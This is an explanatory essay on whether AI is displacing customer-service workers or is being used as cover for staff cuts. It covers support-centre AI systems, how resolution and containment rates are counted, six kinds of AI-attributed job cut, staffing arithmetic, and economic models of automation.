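# Is AI replacing customer-service workers, or are managers using it as cover for cutting staff?

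## Customer-service work and the AI systems that now do part of it

Many companies now answer customers with conversational AI, software that talks or writes in ordinary language and can often take actions in a customer's account. Some executives say this software has removed the need for much of their support staff. Critics reply that managers wanted to cut those staff anyway and are using AI as an excuse.

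Intercom makes the executives' case in *Transformation in action*, saying that without Fin, the AI system it sells, it would have needed at least 100 more support staff to meet demand that has risen more than 300% since 2022. Isabelle Zdatny of Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, comes closer to the critics. In Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), she said that too many companies deploy AI "to cut costs, not solve problems". That is different from saying that AI is an excuse, because a company that saves money with a bad chatbot may still have replaced somebody with it.

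### The job

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Customer Service Representatives*, representatives answer questions, take orders, process payments, change account details, and handle returns and complaints. They mostly work by phone, though some also use email, text, live chat or social media. They held about 2.7 million US jobs in 2025. Retailers employ 15% of them and insurers 12%. Representatives in shops may spend hours on their feet helping customers in person, so the occupation extends beyond call centres, and chatbots are not a direct substitute for everyone in it.

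Customer-service representatives earned a median of $21.53 an hour in May 2025, compared with $24.51 for all occupations. New representatives typically need a high school diploma and get two to four weeks of training, although banks and insurers may train them for several months. Some states require a licence to give out information about financial products. Representatives may have to answer a set number of calls while supervisors monitor them.

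A company can run its own support centre or pay a contractor to run one. The Bureau classes contract call centres under business support services, an industry that also includes firms such as debt collectors. The industry employs 8% of US customer-service representatives and pays them a median of $17.68 an hour, compared with $22.47 at insurers. The 8% is only a rough guide to how much support work companies contract out, because it excludes contractors' employees abroad.

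People leave the job often. The Bureau projects that the occupation will shrink by 5% by 2035, but it still expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. Those leavers are roughly 11% of the workforce each year, not counting people who move between support centres. A manager who stops replacing leavers can therefore shrink a team by about a tenth in a year without laying anyone off.

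### Earlier ways to cut the labour

Companies were cutting the cost of customer service long before conversational AI. Phone menus let callers press a key to hear a balance or reach the right department. Websites and apps then let customers track a parcel or change an address themselves, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics still cites this kind of self-service as a reason it expects the occupation to decline. Offshoring moved the work to staff in lower-wage countries such as India or the Philippines, so customers still dealt with a person but the company paid less.

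Scripted chatbots came closer to replacing the conversation itself. In a sample refund dialogue from Google Cloud, the bot asks how many items the customer wants to return, then offers a fixed list of reasons. The customer picks "others", types "poor quality", and has to confirm this before the bot moves on to the method of payment. This works as long as the customer gives answers the script anticipates, but the number of possible paths grows quickly. Fin points out that a process touching five systems, each with three possible states, has 243 paths, and that designers of scripted bots cover the main one and a handful of exceptions. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical model of the support centre, includes the customers whose problems the script doesn't cover. The chatbot tries each of its programmed answers in turn, and when they run out it makes a "cold" transfer, so the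 customer has to start again with a human.

### One refund request in 2026

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a lamp arrived broken and they want their money back.

The system has to establish who is writing. It commonly asks for an email address and looks up the matching profile, as in Salesforce's instructions for developers. The rules in τ-bench, a widely used simulated test of customer-service AI, are slightly stricter. As *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces them, the system must find the account by email, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already given an account number. Banks need stricter checks. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking systems against simulated fraudsters, requires a match on two of four personal details. It calls identity verification the "single most important lever", because a system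 that can move money will do so for a thief who passes the check.

Next the system fetches the order from the shop's records and applies the returns policy. In the refund procedure that Fin publishes, the language model handles the conversation, but ordinary code checks the dates against a limit such as 30 days, because a language model may get the calculation wrong. The shop also decides what the system offers. One merchant's instructions, in Torrez's *Refund and Return Conversations*, tell the AI to ask for photos, then propose store credit, then an exchange, then a repair, and to mention a refund only as the last option. Some customers whose cases are marked "resolved" will have accepted something they did not ask for.

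If the photo shows damage and the lamp cost less than a threshold ($100 in Fin's example), the system sends the refund through the shop's payment processor. Under the τ-bench rules, it must first list what it is about to do and wait for a clear yes. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) explain from their work at the digital bank Nubank that a language model may repeat a command when it gets no clear reply, which could give the customer two refunds. The engineers therefore build each action so that a repeated command has no further effect.

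Above the threshold, the system passes the case to a human along with the order, the photo and the conversation so far. Nubank's system also hands over cases when a request falls outside its written routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence in an answer is low. The representative no longer has to ask the basic questions, which saves time even on contacts the AI doesn't finish.

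An AI system's ability to act on a customer's request seems to matter a good deal. Nubank's first AI system for customers asking about a missing bank card could only search help articles or transfer the customer. Later versions could also track the parcel and send a new card, and the share of customers who finished without a human rose by 29 percentage points in a randomised comparison. Gupta and colleagues also made other changes, including to the written routines, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the new abilities. Their system for overdue debts gained only 2.9 points.

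### Assisting a representative, or replacing one

Companies can use much the same technology to help representatives instead of having it deal with customers. The AI drafts a reply or finds the relevant policy, and a representative decides whether to use it. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises service managers, recommends that companies invest in both assistants for human staff and voice systems that talk to customers. With an assistant, a person still handles every contact, so the company saves money only if each contact takes less time.

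A tool that assists representatives can later replace them. *Amazon customer service workers are scared AI will replace them* (Burleigh, 2024) describes an internal tool that gave Amazon's representatives a dialogue to follow. Staff noticed that when the tool settled a refund, it addressed its final message to the customer rather than to them. One manager told *Fortune* that a superior had confirmed that Amazon was training the software to replace frontline staff. Amazon did not comment on that concern, and the account rests on what employees told reporters. Still, if a tool already writes finished messages to customers, a company could remove the employees who forward them with little change to the tool.

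Measures of AI exposure, which score an occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do or is already doing, can obscure this distinction. Researchers usually start with a list of tasks, often from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They rate whether AI could do each task or speed it up, or check usage records for people already using AI for it, then combine the results into one number. Customer service scores high on almost any method, because the refund above involves nearly every duty on the Bureau's list. But a task can count as exposed whether the AI drafts for a human or works alone, and the score doesn't reflect whether a particular company can use the AI. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* predicts that many support centres will automate less than projected. Some handle matters where a mistake brings legal or financial liability,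 some have never written down the knowledge the AI would need, and others have not connected it to their back-office systems.

### Containment and resolution

The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, while the resolution rate is the share in which the customer's problem was solved. If 100 people contact a company and 20 reach a representative, the containment rate is 80%. If 50 of the other 80 got what they needed and 30 gave up, the AI resolved only 50% of contacts. A company that reports 80% containment is giving an accurate figure, but it includes the 30 customers who gave up.

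Containment, the share of conversations that never reach a human, is criticized even by vendors. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* says that it cannot separate a satisfied customer from one who "gave up in frustration". Lazzaro (2026) makes the same argument for Ada, another vendor, in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*. A company can also raise containment by making its staff hard to reach. Conversely, Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise satisfaction with its AI by sending difficult or angry customers straight to humans, though this lowers the self-service rate.

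Resolution is the better measure, but vendors mostly infer it from silence. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after an answer without asking for anything more. It charges $0.99 in either case. The second case includes customers who leave in frustration and, under one setting, those who ask for a human but go quiet after being asked for more information. Fin does not charge when it hands a frustrated customer to a human, and it cancels the charge if a customer later returns to the same conversation. It does not cancel the charge if the customer gives up and phones instead, as a user pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on the company's forum. SparrowDesk, a smaller vendor, treats 24 hours of silence as success.

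A lack of complaints is weak evidence that customers' problems were solved. In Qualtrics's 2025 survey of more than 20,000 consumers, 30% said they tell nobody about a bad experience. As a simple check, CX Network, a trade publication, suggests counting the "contained" customers (those the AI handled without a human agent) who call back about the same issue within 48 or 72 hours.

### What deployed systems resolve

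The highest figures come from the companies that sell the systems. When Salesforce (2026) announced in September that it had completed its purchase of Fin, formerly Intercom, it put Fin's average resolution rate at 76%. An earlier Fin page gave 67%, and an Intercom page from around the start of 2025 gave 54%. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* puts new deployments across the industry at 40–60% and mature ones at 60–80%. All of these figures come from a seller that charges for each resolution. The rise in Fin's rate is more informative than its level, since a generous counting rule would inflate the older figures too, although Fin's mix of clients has also changed.

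*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports developers' tests of their own deployed service bot. Reviewers judged 89.5% of its sampled conversations to be accurate, against 79% for the system it replaced. These figures measure only accuracy, and an accurate answer doesn't always solve the customer's problem.

Customers give a much bleaker account. *AI cynicism threatens loyalty*, from Home of Direct Commerce, reports a Qualtrics survey in which only 35% said AI support actually solves their problem. *Consumers prefer talking to people in customer service*, from CX Dive, covers a YouGov poll of more than 4,700 people in which 46% said AI service rarely or never leads to a successful outcome. These sponsors also have commercial interests. Qualtrics sells tools for finding out why customers are unhappy, and Pegasystems, which paid for the YouGov poll, sells customer-service software. Gartner's survey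 of 3,566 customers had more mixed results. Half said generative AI makes their dealings with companies easier, and 87% said being able to reach a human is essential.

The counting rule probably explains part of the gap between 76% and 35%, but the systems also differ. Fin's clients have bought one of the newer products, while survey respondents may be thinking of every bot they have used, including scripted ones. None of these figures comes from a disinterested party that tracked whether real customers' problems were solved.

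Simulated tests avoid the problem of silence because the tester can check whether the system made the right changes to the account. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, another vendor, reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of airline, retail and telecom tasks. Its banking test is much harder, and each task draws on an average of 18.6 documents. The best model passed 25.5% of the banking tasks in March 2026. A later one passed 37.4%, but only 20.6% when it had to succeed on all four attempts at a task. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, has since listed a top score of 51.3%. Results also depend heavily on how well the system is set up. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), service systems built by experts passed 82.2% of tasks, while those built by the best AI coding system passed 23.9%.

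A resolution rate also covers only the conversations in which the AI took part. Intercom's reports to its clients list the share of conversations involving the AI separately, as the "involvement rate". If the AI takes part in half of a company's conversations and resolves 76% of those, it resolves 38% of the total. The share of working hours it saves will be smaller still if, as seems likely, it resolves the conversations that representatives would have handled fastest.

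## What it means to say that AI cost someone a job

AI has cost someone a job at a company if the company would employ more people without it, with everything else the same. This test is counterfactual because it compares the company's actual employment with its employment in a situation that never happened. A system that resolves 38% of a company's conversations may not have cost anyone a job, because the company may have more customers than before or its representatives may spend longer with each one.

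Intercom says it would have needed at least 100 more support staff without Fin, its AI agent. If the company would have hired those people, AI cost them jobs, even though nobody was dismissed. But the claim is hard to check, because Intercom might have let customers wait longer instead of hiring.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market with and without AI systems that compete with people for jobs at 70% of the human wage. Firms dismissed about 22 people in each run, and 94% of those people found work again at some point. By the end, 12.2 fewer people had jobs than in the matching run without AI. When dismissals were ruled out, AI still reduced employment by 5 people because it filled openings that would otherwise have gone to people. The sizes of these effects depend on the assumed prices, but a count of layoffs is a poor measure of displacement because it includes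 people who find other work and misses people who are not hired in the first place.

The answer also depends on whether we imagine the employer without its own AI or a world without any AI. If customers ask ChatGPT how to reset a router instead of phoning the manufacturer, the manufacturer's support centre loses work to AI that it neither bought nor controls. Claims about a company's layoffs usually concern the company's own AI, while national employment figures reflect the effects of both companies' and customers' use of AI.

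### Tasks and beliefs

AI can take over all of a worker's tasks without being the reason the worker lost the job. Suppose a company has decided to close a team of 50 in Ohio and will send the work to Manila if its chatbot trial fails. The trial succeeds, so AI now does the team's work, but the 50 people would have lost their jobs anyway. AI took the jobs that people in Manila would have been hired to do.

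Managers can sincerely believe that AI will do the work and be wrong. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI* reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying that a new chatbot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, and then withdrew the redundancies within weeks. The reversal suggests that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, but it doesn't show that anyone lied. A manager could also use AI as a pretext and later find that the software does the job quite well.

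### Six kinds of cut

The plainest kind is **work taken over by AI**. iPhone in Canada's *Rogers Turns to AI Chatbot, Cuts Partner Call Centre Jobs* (2025) reports that Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, ended its contract with the call-centre firm Foundever, and that employment lawyers put the losses at roughly 900 Canadian jobs. If Rogers's chatbot now answers the contacts those people handled, AI displaced them, although Rogers's own headcount wouldn't show it because they worked for a contractor. Rogers confirmed that it had ended the contract, but a lawyer who had heard from dozens of the workers said only that a shift to AI chat had "reportedly" set off the layoffs. In Australia, a company may find contractors' staff easier to cut because, according to the human-resources publication People Matters, the legal duties to consult and pay redundancy generally don't cover them.

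A **hiring freeze made possible by AI** is also displacement. When representatives leave and AI handles their contacts, the company can leave their posts empty. Applicants lose out, and may never learn that a job would have existed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms about how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring one more entry-level employee. Managers who already used AI more were more willing to do so. The vacancy was hypothetical, though, and in a real company weak sales can also cause a hiring freeze.

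In an **anticipatory cut**, the dismissals come before the AI can do the work. A centre might let 100 representatives go in March because it expects a voice system to be ready in September. Until then, the remaining staff take more calls or customers wait. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that executives say they have made such cuts. AI is a cause here, since without it the managers would have kept the 100 people, but it hasn't displaced them, because it isn't doing their work. If the system performs as hoped in September, the cut becomes displacement then. Whether the cut is also cover depends on what the company says. The company may be truthful in saying it expects AI to take over these jobs, even if the decision is a bad one, but it would be false to say that AI already has. Peter Cappelli of the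 Wharton School, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*, gives "it hasn't happened yet" as one reason to be sceptical of such announcements.

Companies can also make **a cut to pay for AI spending**. *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI* (Chapman, 2026) describes companies moving money from workers to AI. Meta, for example, said it would lay off about 8,000 people, around 10% of its workforce, while spending more on AI infrastructure and expert hires. In customer service, a retailer might close its evening phone line and spend the wages on computing power for its product search. The representatives would still have jobs if the retailer weren't buying AI, but this isn't displacement, because the AI does none of their work and customers who used to phone in the evening now reach nobody. The cut is cover if the retailer says that AI has replaced the evening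 team.

In **offshoring announced as automation**, people abroad still do the work. Qantas, the Australian airline, said in November 2026 that it would cut 850 jobs and outsource some corporate functions as part of an AI-driven overhaul. *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) reports that the functions would go to the consulting firm Accenture, mainly in India, and that AI would transform them afterwards. Uri Gal of the University of Sydney Business School asked why, if AI is making the jobs redundant, the company first needs to transfer the work to other employees. Qantas's plan may still lead to automation later, but the Australian jobs will go before that happens. The Qantas jobs were corporate, but *Concentrix Outsource Currys Contact Centre Jobs* describes a similar move at a support centre. Concentrix, which runs customer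 support for the British electronics retailer Currys, told staff that their jobs might go to India and South Africa. It would have been using AI as cover if it had called the move an AI transformation, but it openly said the aim was to "optimise costs".

Finally, **an employer can attribute job cuts to AI when they have other causes**. Suppose a contract call centre loses the client that brought in a fifth of its calls, dismisses 200 people, and says that AI has made it more efficient. AI has displaced none of them, and this is the simplest form of AI washing. *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026) quotes Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group, who argues that many organisations hired too many people during and after the pandemic and are now shedding them "with AI as the façade".

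### "Management is"

Some writers object to the idea that AI takes people's jobs. An essay in Gizmodo argues that management, not robots, is coming for people's jobs. On this view, talk of AI taking jobs hides the fact that somebody decided to cut them, usually to save money, and could have decided otherwise.

Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, concluded that the effects people attribute to a technology come from the choices of those with the power to select it, though workers' resistance can change the outcome. Noble studied how American industry automated the machine tools that cut metal parts. Two methods could do this. Record-playback stored the movements of a skilled machinist making the first part, so the machine could repeat them. Numerical control translated an engineering drawing into coded instructions and bypassed the machinist's skill. The US Air Force spent at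 least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959 and paid for more than 100 of the machines, which created a market for them.

Fleming (2018), in *Robots and Organization Studies*, connects this idea with labour process theory. That tradition, associated with Harry Braverman (1974), examines how the use of technology reflects the aims of powerful people. Fleming uses the term "bounded automation" to describe how wages, power within organisations and the nature of a task limit the use of machines. In Delhi, for instance, men dive into blocked sewers for £3.50 a day, while London and Oslo mostly use automated equipment. The machines exist, but labour in Delhi is too cheap to be worth replacing. The same reasoning applies to a support centre that could buy a chatbot or send its calls to a country with lower wages.

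One reply is that competition leaves managers little choice. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models several identical companies that can replace workers with AI. Converted to dollars, the paper's illustrative values are $100 a day for a worker and $30 for AI to do the same task, so a company saves $70 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers $30 of the lost wage from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are ten companies, the one that dismissed the worker bears only $3.50 of that loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

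Each company therefore automates more than would be best for all ten. In the model, each additional task costs more to connect to the AI than the last. Each company automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *s* is the saving, *ℓ* the lost sales, *N* the number of companies and *k* the rate at which the connection cost rises. Acting together, the companies would choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. With the values above, each automates 1.9 times as much as the group would choose, provided neither formula reaches 100%. Even a manager who foresees this does better by automating, whatever the rivals do.

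In the basic version of the model, a company that keeps its staff gives up profit but does not automatically go out of business. The sales lost when support centres cut representatives are probably tiny anyway, because representatives make up a small share of most companies' customers. Most of the pressure to cut staff comes from the money it saves. Managers can still choose between attrition and dismissals, wait until the AI works, or use the saved hours to answer customers faster.

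Chinese tribunals have held employers responsible for job losses that followed their adoption of AI. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a quality supervisor, surnamed Zhou, whose work AI took over. Zhou refused a lower post that would have cut his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan, and the company ended his contract. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful because AI replacement was not a "major change in the objective circumstances", a legal ground that typically covers events such as a relocation or merger. In an earlier case, a Beijing arbitration panel recognised that a company had adopted AI to stay competitive, but it called the move voluntary and held the company responsible.

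That seems right to me as a matter of logic as well as law.

A manager's decision to cut a job and the AI that made the cut worthwhile can both be necessary for the job to disappear, so AI can be a cause even when a manager made the decision. Falling sales also cause job losses through managers' decisions.

### Dividing 300 lost jobs

Job cuts often have several causes. When British Gas cut 1,300 contact-centre jobs, its parent company, Centrica, gave one explanation for 500 of them and another for the other 800, according to CXM's *British Gas Cuts 1,300 Contact Centre Jobs*. The announcement came with half-year results showing an 18% fall in one measure of earnings.

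A hypothetical support centre employs 1,000 representatives, who each handle 500 contacts a month, for a total of 500,000. Every contact takes the same amount of work.

First, volume falls by 10% to 450,000 contacts, which is enough work for 900 people. The company then installs AI that closes 15% of the remaining contacts, or 67,500. That leaves 382,500 contacts and 765 jobs. Finally, the company moves 65 of those jobs abroad, leaving 700. In this order, lower volume accounts for 100 of the 300 lost jobs, AI for 135 and offshoring for 65.

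If we count the AI first, it closes 15% of the original 500,000 contacts, which is the work of 150 people. The 10% fall in volume then applies to the remaining 425,000 contacts and removes only 85 jobs.

| Order of counting | Lower volume | AI | Offshoring | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Volume, then AI | 100 | 135 | 65 | 300 |
| AI, then volume | 85 | 150 | 65 | 300 |

The 15 jobs that change columns correspond to 7,500 contacts that AI would have closed if customers had still been making them. Either AI or the lower volume alone would have eliminated those jobs. Under a strict counterfactual test, AI therefore accounts for 135 lost jobs, because without it, but with the lower volume and the offshoring, the centre would employ 835 people instead of 700. By the same test, lower volume accounts for 85 and offshoring for 65. The total of 285 leaves out the 15 jobs because reversing only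 one of the two changes wouldn't bring them back. An analyst could attribute 142.5 losses to AI by splitting the 15 evenly, but the even split is a convention.

How the causes are connected makes a larger difference. If the volume fell because customers were getting answers from their own chatbots, the centre would have 935 jobs in a world without any AI, so AI would account for 235 of the lost jobs. If instead the company could move the 65 jobs abroad only because AI translates for the new staff, removing the company's AI would save 200 jobs at the centre, although 65 of those are jobs that people abroad now do.

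In the original example, a company that blamed AI for all 300 job losses would be exaggerating by at least half, and a critic who dismissed the whole announcement as AI washing would be wrong about at least 135 of them.

### Evidence that would separate the cases

A company's internal records could settle much of this. The most useful records would cover the months before and after a staff cut and include customer contacts handled by representatives abroad.

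| Kind of cut | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Work taken over by AI | AI resolves contacts that representatives used to handle, and few of those customers come back by another route |
| Hiring freeze made possible by AI | The company had budgeted for replacements, then left posts empty as AI took more contacts |
| Anticipatory cut | Dismissals come before the AI handles the work, and the business case relies on forecasts |
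| Cut to pay for AI spending | Managers move wage money to an AI budget, while the AI does none of the lost team's work |
| Offshoring announced as automation | Staff or contractor bills abroad rise as local jobs disappear, and the work moves with them |
| Other causes with an AI label | Lost clients, lower sales or earlier overhiring explain the cut, and AI handles little of the work |

Timing alone can mislead, because a company may install AI in the same month it loses a large client. A comparison with similar teams that did not get the AI would help, as long as the company did not choose the teams that got it because it already planned to shrink them. To judge whether managers sincerely attributed the cuts to AI, one would need the trial results and forecasts they had seen when they decided.

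Outsiders usually learn much less. Carey (2026) reports in *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* that Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its customer-service operation in July 2026 as part of a restructuring to "embrace artificial intelligence". That phrase could describe any of the six. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests a modest check: a plan that doesn't specify which work will be redesigned looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

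The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require public companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people they had laid off, and how many vacated posts they had decided not to fill, for reasons "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating the work. Those two counts would cover direct replacement and hiring freezes. But the employer would still decide what "substantially" means, so the company in the example could defend reporting either 135 or 150.

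## When automation reduces a support centre's staff, in theory

The example of 1,000 representatives treated every contact as the same amount of work. In a real support centre a balance enquiry might take two minutes and a disputed insurance claim half an hour, so AI can close a large share of contacts and still leave most of the work. Planners convert contacts into staff with a simple formula:

*representatives needed = contacts reaching humans × average handling time ÷ productive hours per representative*

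Contacts reaching humans exclude those that customers settle on a website or with AI, but include customers who call again about the same problem.

Average handling time is the average of talk time plus the work after the call, such as writing up notes. *Contact Center Management on Fast Forward* (2025), a handbook for managers, defines talk time as everything from "hello" to "goodbye", including time on hold while the representative asks a supervisor for help. Handling time has to be adjusted for chat, because a representative can usually handle two or three chats at once, according to *A Practice-Oriented Overview of Call Center Workforce Planning*, a review of how support centres decide on staffing. If a representative handles two 12-minute chats at once, each uses six minutes of working time.

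Productive hours are the paid hours that representatives spend handling contacts. Some of their other paid time goes to holidays, illness, training, meetings and breaks, which planners call shrinkage, and some is spent waiting for the next call. NICE's *Staffing Reference Guide*, a manual for support-centre software, uses 25% shrinkage as an example and assumes that representatives on duty are busy 85% of the time. At those rates, someone paid for 160 hours a month is on duty for 120 and handles contacts for 102.

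A manager can't eliminate the time agents spend waiting for calls. Calls arrive at random, and centres commonly aim to answer 80% of them within 20 seconds, so they need spare staff. The number of spare staff needed grows roughly with the square root of the workload. If a centre with enough work for 100 people needs 10 extra, a centre with a quarter of the work needs 5 extra, not 2.5. So when AI reduces a centre's work, staff numbers fall by a slightly smaller percentage than the work does. The examples below leave out this small effect.

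### Fewer contacts, but longer ones

Suppose a centre receives 100,000 contacts a month. Some are easy and take 4 minutes, and the others take 9.

| Contacts | Number | Minutes each | Hours of work | Representatives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 40,000 | 4 | 2,667 | 26 |
| Hard | 60,000 | 9 | 9,000 | 88 |
| All | 100,000 | 7 on average | 11,667 | 114 |

If AI closes every easy contact, it removes 40% of the contacts but only 23% of the work, and the centre still needs 88 representatives. The average handling time rises from 7 minutes to 9 even though nobody is working more slowly.

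A manager who cut staff in line with contacts would keep 69 people and be about 20 short. This mistake is easy to make because many centres plan by ratio. In the workforce-planning review's example, a forecast 20% above last year's means 20% more people and budget. The ratio works only while the mix of contacts stays the same.

For the same reason, nobody can convert a resolution rate into a number of jobs without knowing which contacts the AI resolves. An AI that closed 20,000 of the hard contacts would save 3,000 hours, more than one that closed all 40,000 easy ones. AI can also shorten the contacts it doesn't close. If its notes cut each hard contact from 9 minutes to 8, the total saving would rise from 23% to 31%.

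The saving shrinks if customers phone after the AI fails to help them. Suppose 10,000 of the 40,000 customers with easy questions do this. If each call takes the usual 4 minutes, the saving falls from 23% to 17%. If each takes 9 minutes, because the customer is annoyed and the representative has to undo what the AI did, the saving falls to 10%. At 9 minutes a call, the AI would save no work if 44% of the 40,000 phoned. The company could still report that its AI had contained 40% of contacts, as long as it didn't link the phone calls to the earlier chats.

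Cutting too many staff also leads to another kind of repeat call, from people who hang up in the queue and try again. These raise the call count without adding much work, since nobody answered the first attempt. A manager who looks only at incoming calls may then overestimate how many more staff the centre needs.

### Would cheaper service create more work?

AI might make service so much cheaper that companies provide a lot more of it. People often call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found new uses for cheap steam power. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo has applied the idea to call-centre jobs in the Philippines. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues more generally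 that human wants aren't fixed and that higher productivity should increase the demand for labour.

In the example, human work would have to grow by about 30%, from 9,000 hours back to 11,667, to restore the old headcount. That would take almost 18,000 more hard contacts a month. Extra easy questions wouldn't add to the human work, because AI would answer them. If one new contact in five needed a human for 9 minutes, the centre would have to receive about 89,000 new contacts a month, nearly doubling its original volume, to get its 26 jobs back.

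This could happen at a company that had been rationing service, perhaps by closing its phone line at five or keeping people waiting so long that many gave up. If the savings from AI pay for longer hours and shorter queues, customers with hard problems who never got through before will reach a representative.

Automation could also reduce staffing at a company that gains customers. Such a company would have hired more people without AI, so its current headcount should be compared with the number it would otherwise have needed. With 30% more customers and no AI, the centre would need 148 representatives. If it has AI and still employs 114, AI has eliminated 34 jobs, unless AI was also the reason the customers came.

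The Jevons argument is weakest where people make contact because something has gone wrong. A shopper whose lamp arrived broken doesn't want more support conversations just because they have become cheaper. *A Practice-Oriented Overview of Call Center Workforce Planning* notes that companies try to prevent calls through better products and websites, and cites the slogan "the best service is no service". It also found no evidence that the call-centre market was shrinking as self-service spread, which supports the Jevons argument. However, that finding relies on figures from 2019, and the review suggests that organisations had moved other work, such as answering employees' questions about human resources, into units that run like call centres. That would make the market grow even if customers asked for no more help than before.

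### So-so automation

How demand responds also depends on how much money the AI saves. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for those that displace workers without improving productivity or quality much. MIT Sloan gives automated phone customer service and self-checkout kiosks as examples.

In one model, a business needs a range of tasks done, and automation moves some of them from people to machines. Restrepo explains in a survey of the research that this has two effects on employment. The displacement effect reduces employment because people lose the automated tasks, while the productivity effect increases it because lower costs let the business expand and hire people for the remaining tasks. If a machine is barely cheaper than a person, the displacement effect is just as large, but the productivity effect is too small to offset much of it.

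At the US median wage of $21.53 an hour, an easy contact costs the example centre about $2.25 in wages, including the paid time representatives spend away from customers. The table compares Fin's price of $0.99 per resolved conversation with a much higher price and a much lower one. The last column gives the elasticity of demand that would restore the old headcount if the company passed on the whole saving. An elasticity of 2 means a 1% fall in cost brings about 2% more contacts.

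| Price of AI per easy contact | Monthly saving | Saving as share of wages | Elasticity needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2.20 | $2,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| $0.99 | $50,000 | 13% | 1.9 |
| $0.10 | $86,000 | 22% | 1.1 |

The same 26 jobs disappear in every row. At $2.20, the company gets almost nothing in return and has no money to expand. At 10 cents, a moderate response from customers would be enough to bring the jobs back.

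Even the lower figures are hard to reach for a company that runs its own support centre. Its customers usually pay nothing to contact support, so they would benefit only from shorter waits or cheaper products. If support makes up 5% of the company's costs, a 13% saving on support lowers its total costs by about 0.6%, and a price cut of that size is unlikely to bring in 30% more customers. A contractor is better placed because it sells support. If it charges 13% less, its clients may well send it more work, though it will take some of that work from other contractors.

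Wages matter as well. At a quarter of the US median wage, an easy contact would cost about 56 cents, and replacing the representative with a 99-cent AI would lose money. A company might still do it if the AI answered at once, at any hour, and got more answers right. Customers would then gain something, and the technology would no longer be so-so. An AI can also lower the company's costs by making customers spend 20 minutes on a problem that a representative would have fixed in 4, because the company's accounts don't include the customers' time.

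Restrepo finds "wide qualitative support" for the displacement effect in studies of automation. Those studies cover automation in general, so they can't show how the two effects balance in customer service. The balance depends on the size of the productivity gains, which researchers have measured in support centres, and on what the systems cost to run.

### When every company automates

The idea of so-so automation suggests that workers have more to fear from mediocre AI than from excellent AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The AI Layoff Trap*, the model in which each of ten companies automates 1.9 times as much as the group would choose. In an extension of the model, AI produces more per task than a person does. This gives each company another reason to automate, because higher output lets it take sales from its rivals. When all the companies automate,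 these gains cancel out, but the loss of workers' spending remains.

The two models differ because they make different assumptions about demand. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the amount people spend on the industry's products depends on workers' incomes, not prices. Each company also has a fixed number of tasks, so every task it automates removes work that a person did, and lower costs can't lead it to expand and hire people for other tasks. These assumptions rule out the Jevons argument, so the model's results aren't evidence against it.

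The illustrative figures also assume that displaced workers recover 30% of the lost wage. If they found jobs that paid just as well, the industry would lose no sales and companies would automate the right amount. If the new jobs paid better, companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely and cite research on earlier layoffs in which workers suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

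The conclusion still holds if wages fall as people lose jobs. Lower wages would make automation less attractive, but each company would still ignore most of the harm to its rivals. The conclusion also holds if owners spend some of their extra profits on the industry's products. With the same illustrative figures, if owners spent half of their profits this way, each company would still automate about 1.8 times as much as the companies would choose as a group.

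But "what the group would choose" means the level of automation that a cartel would choose to maximise the companies' joint profits. This benchmark gives no weight to customers' gains from lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that workers lose along with owners, but acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates what people gain when AI makes products cheaper. The model has only one industry, so it leaves out money that people spend elsewhere. It also has no central bank, which would normally respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, unless they were already close to zero.

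Within the model, a tax on automation solves the problem completely. With ten companies, the right tax would be $31.50 a day for each job automated, equal to the sales that the other nine lose. A universal basic income, or a tax on profits that the government paid out to workers, would raise living standards but would not change any company's reason to automate. In practice, if only one country taxed automation, companies might move the automated work abroad.

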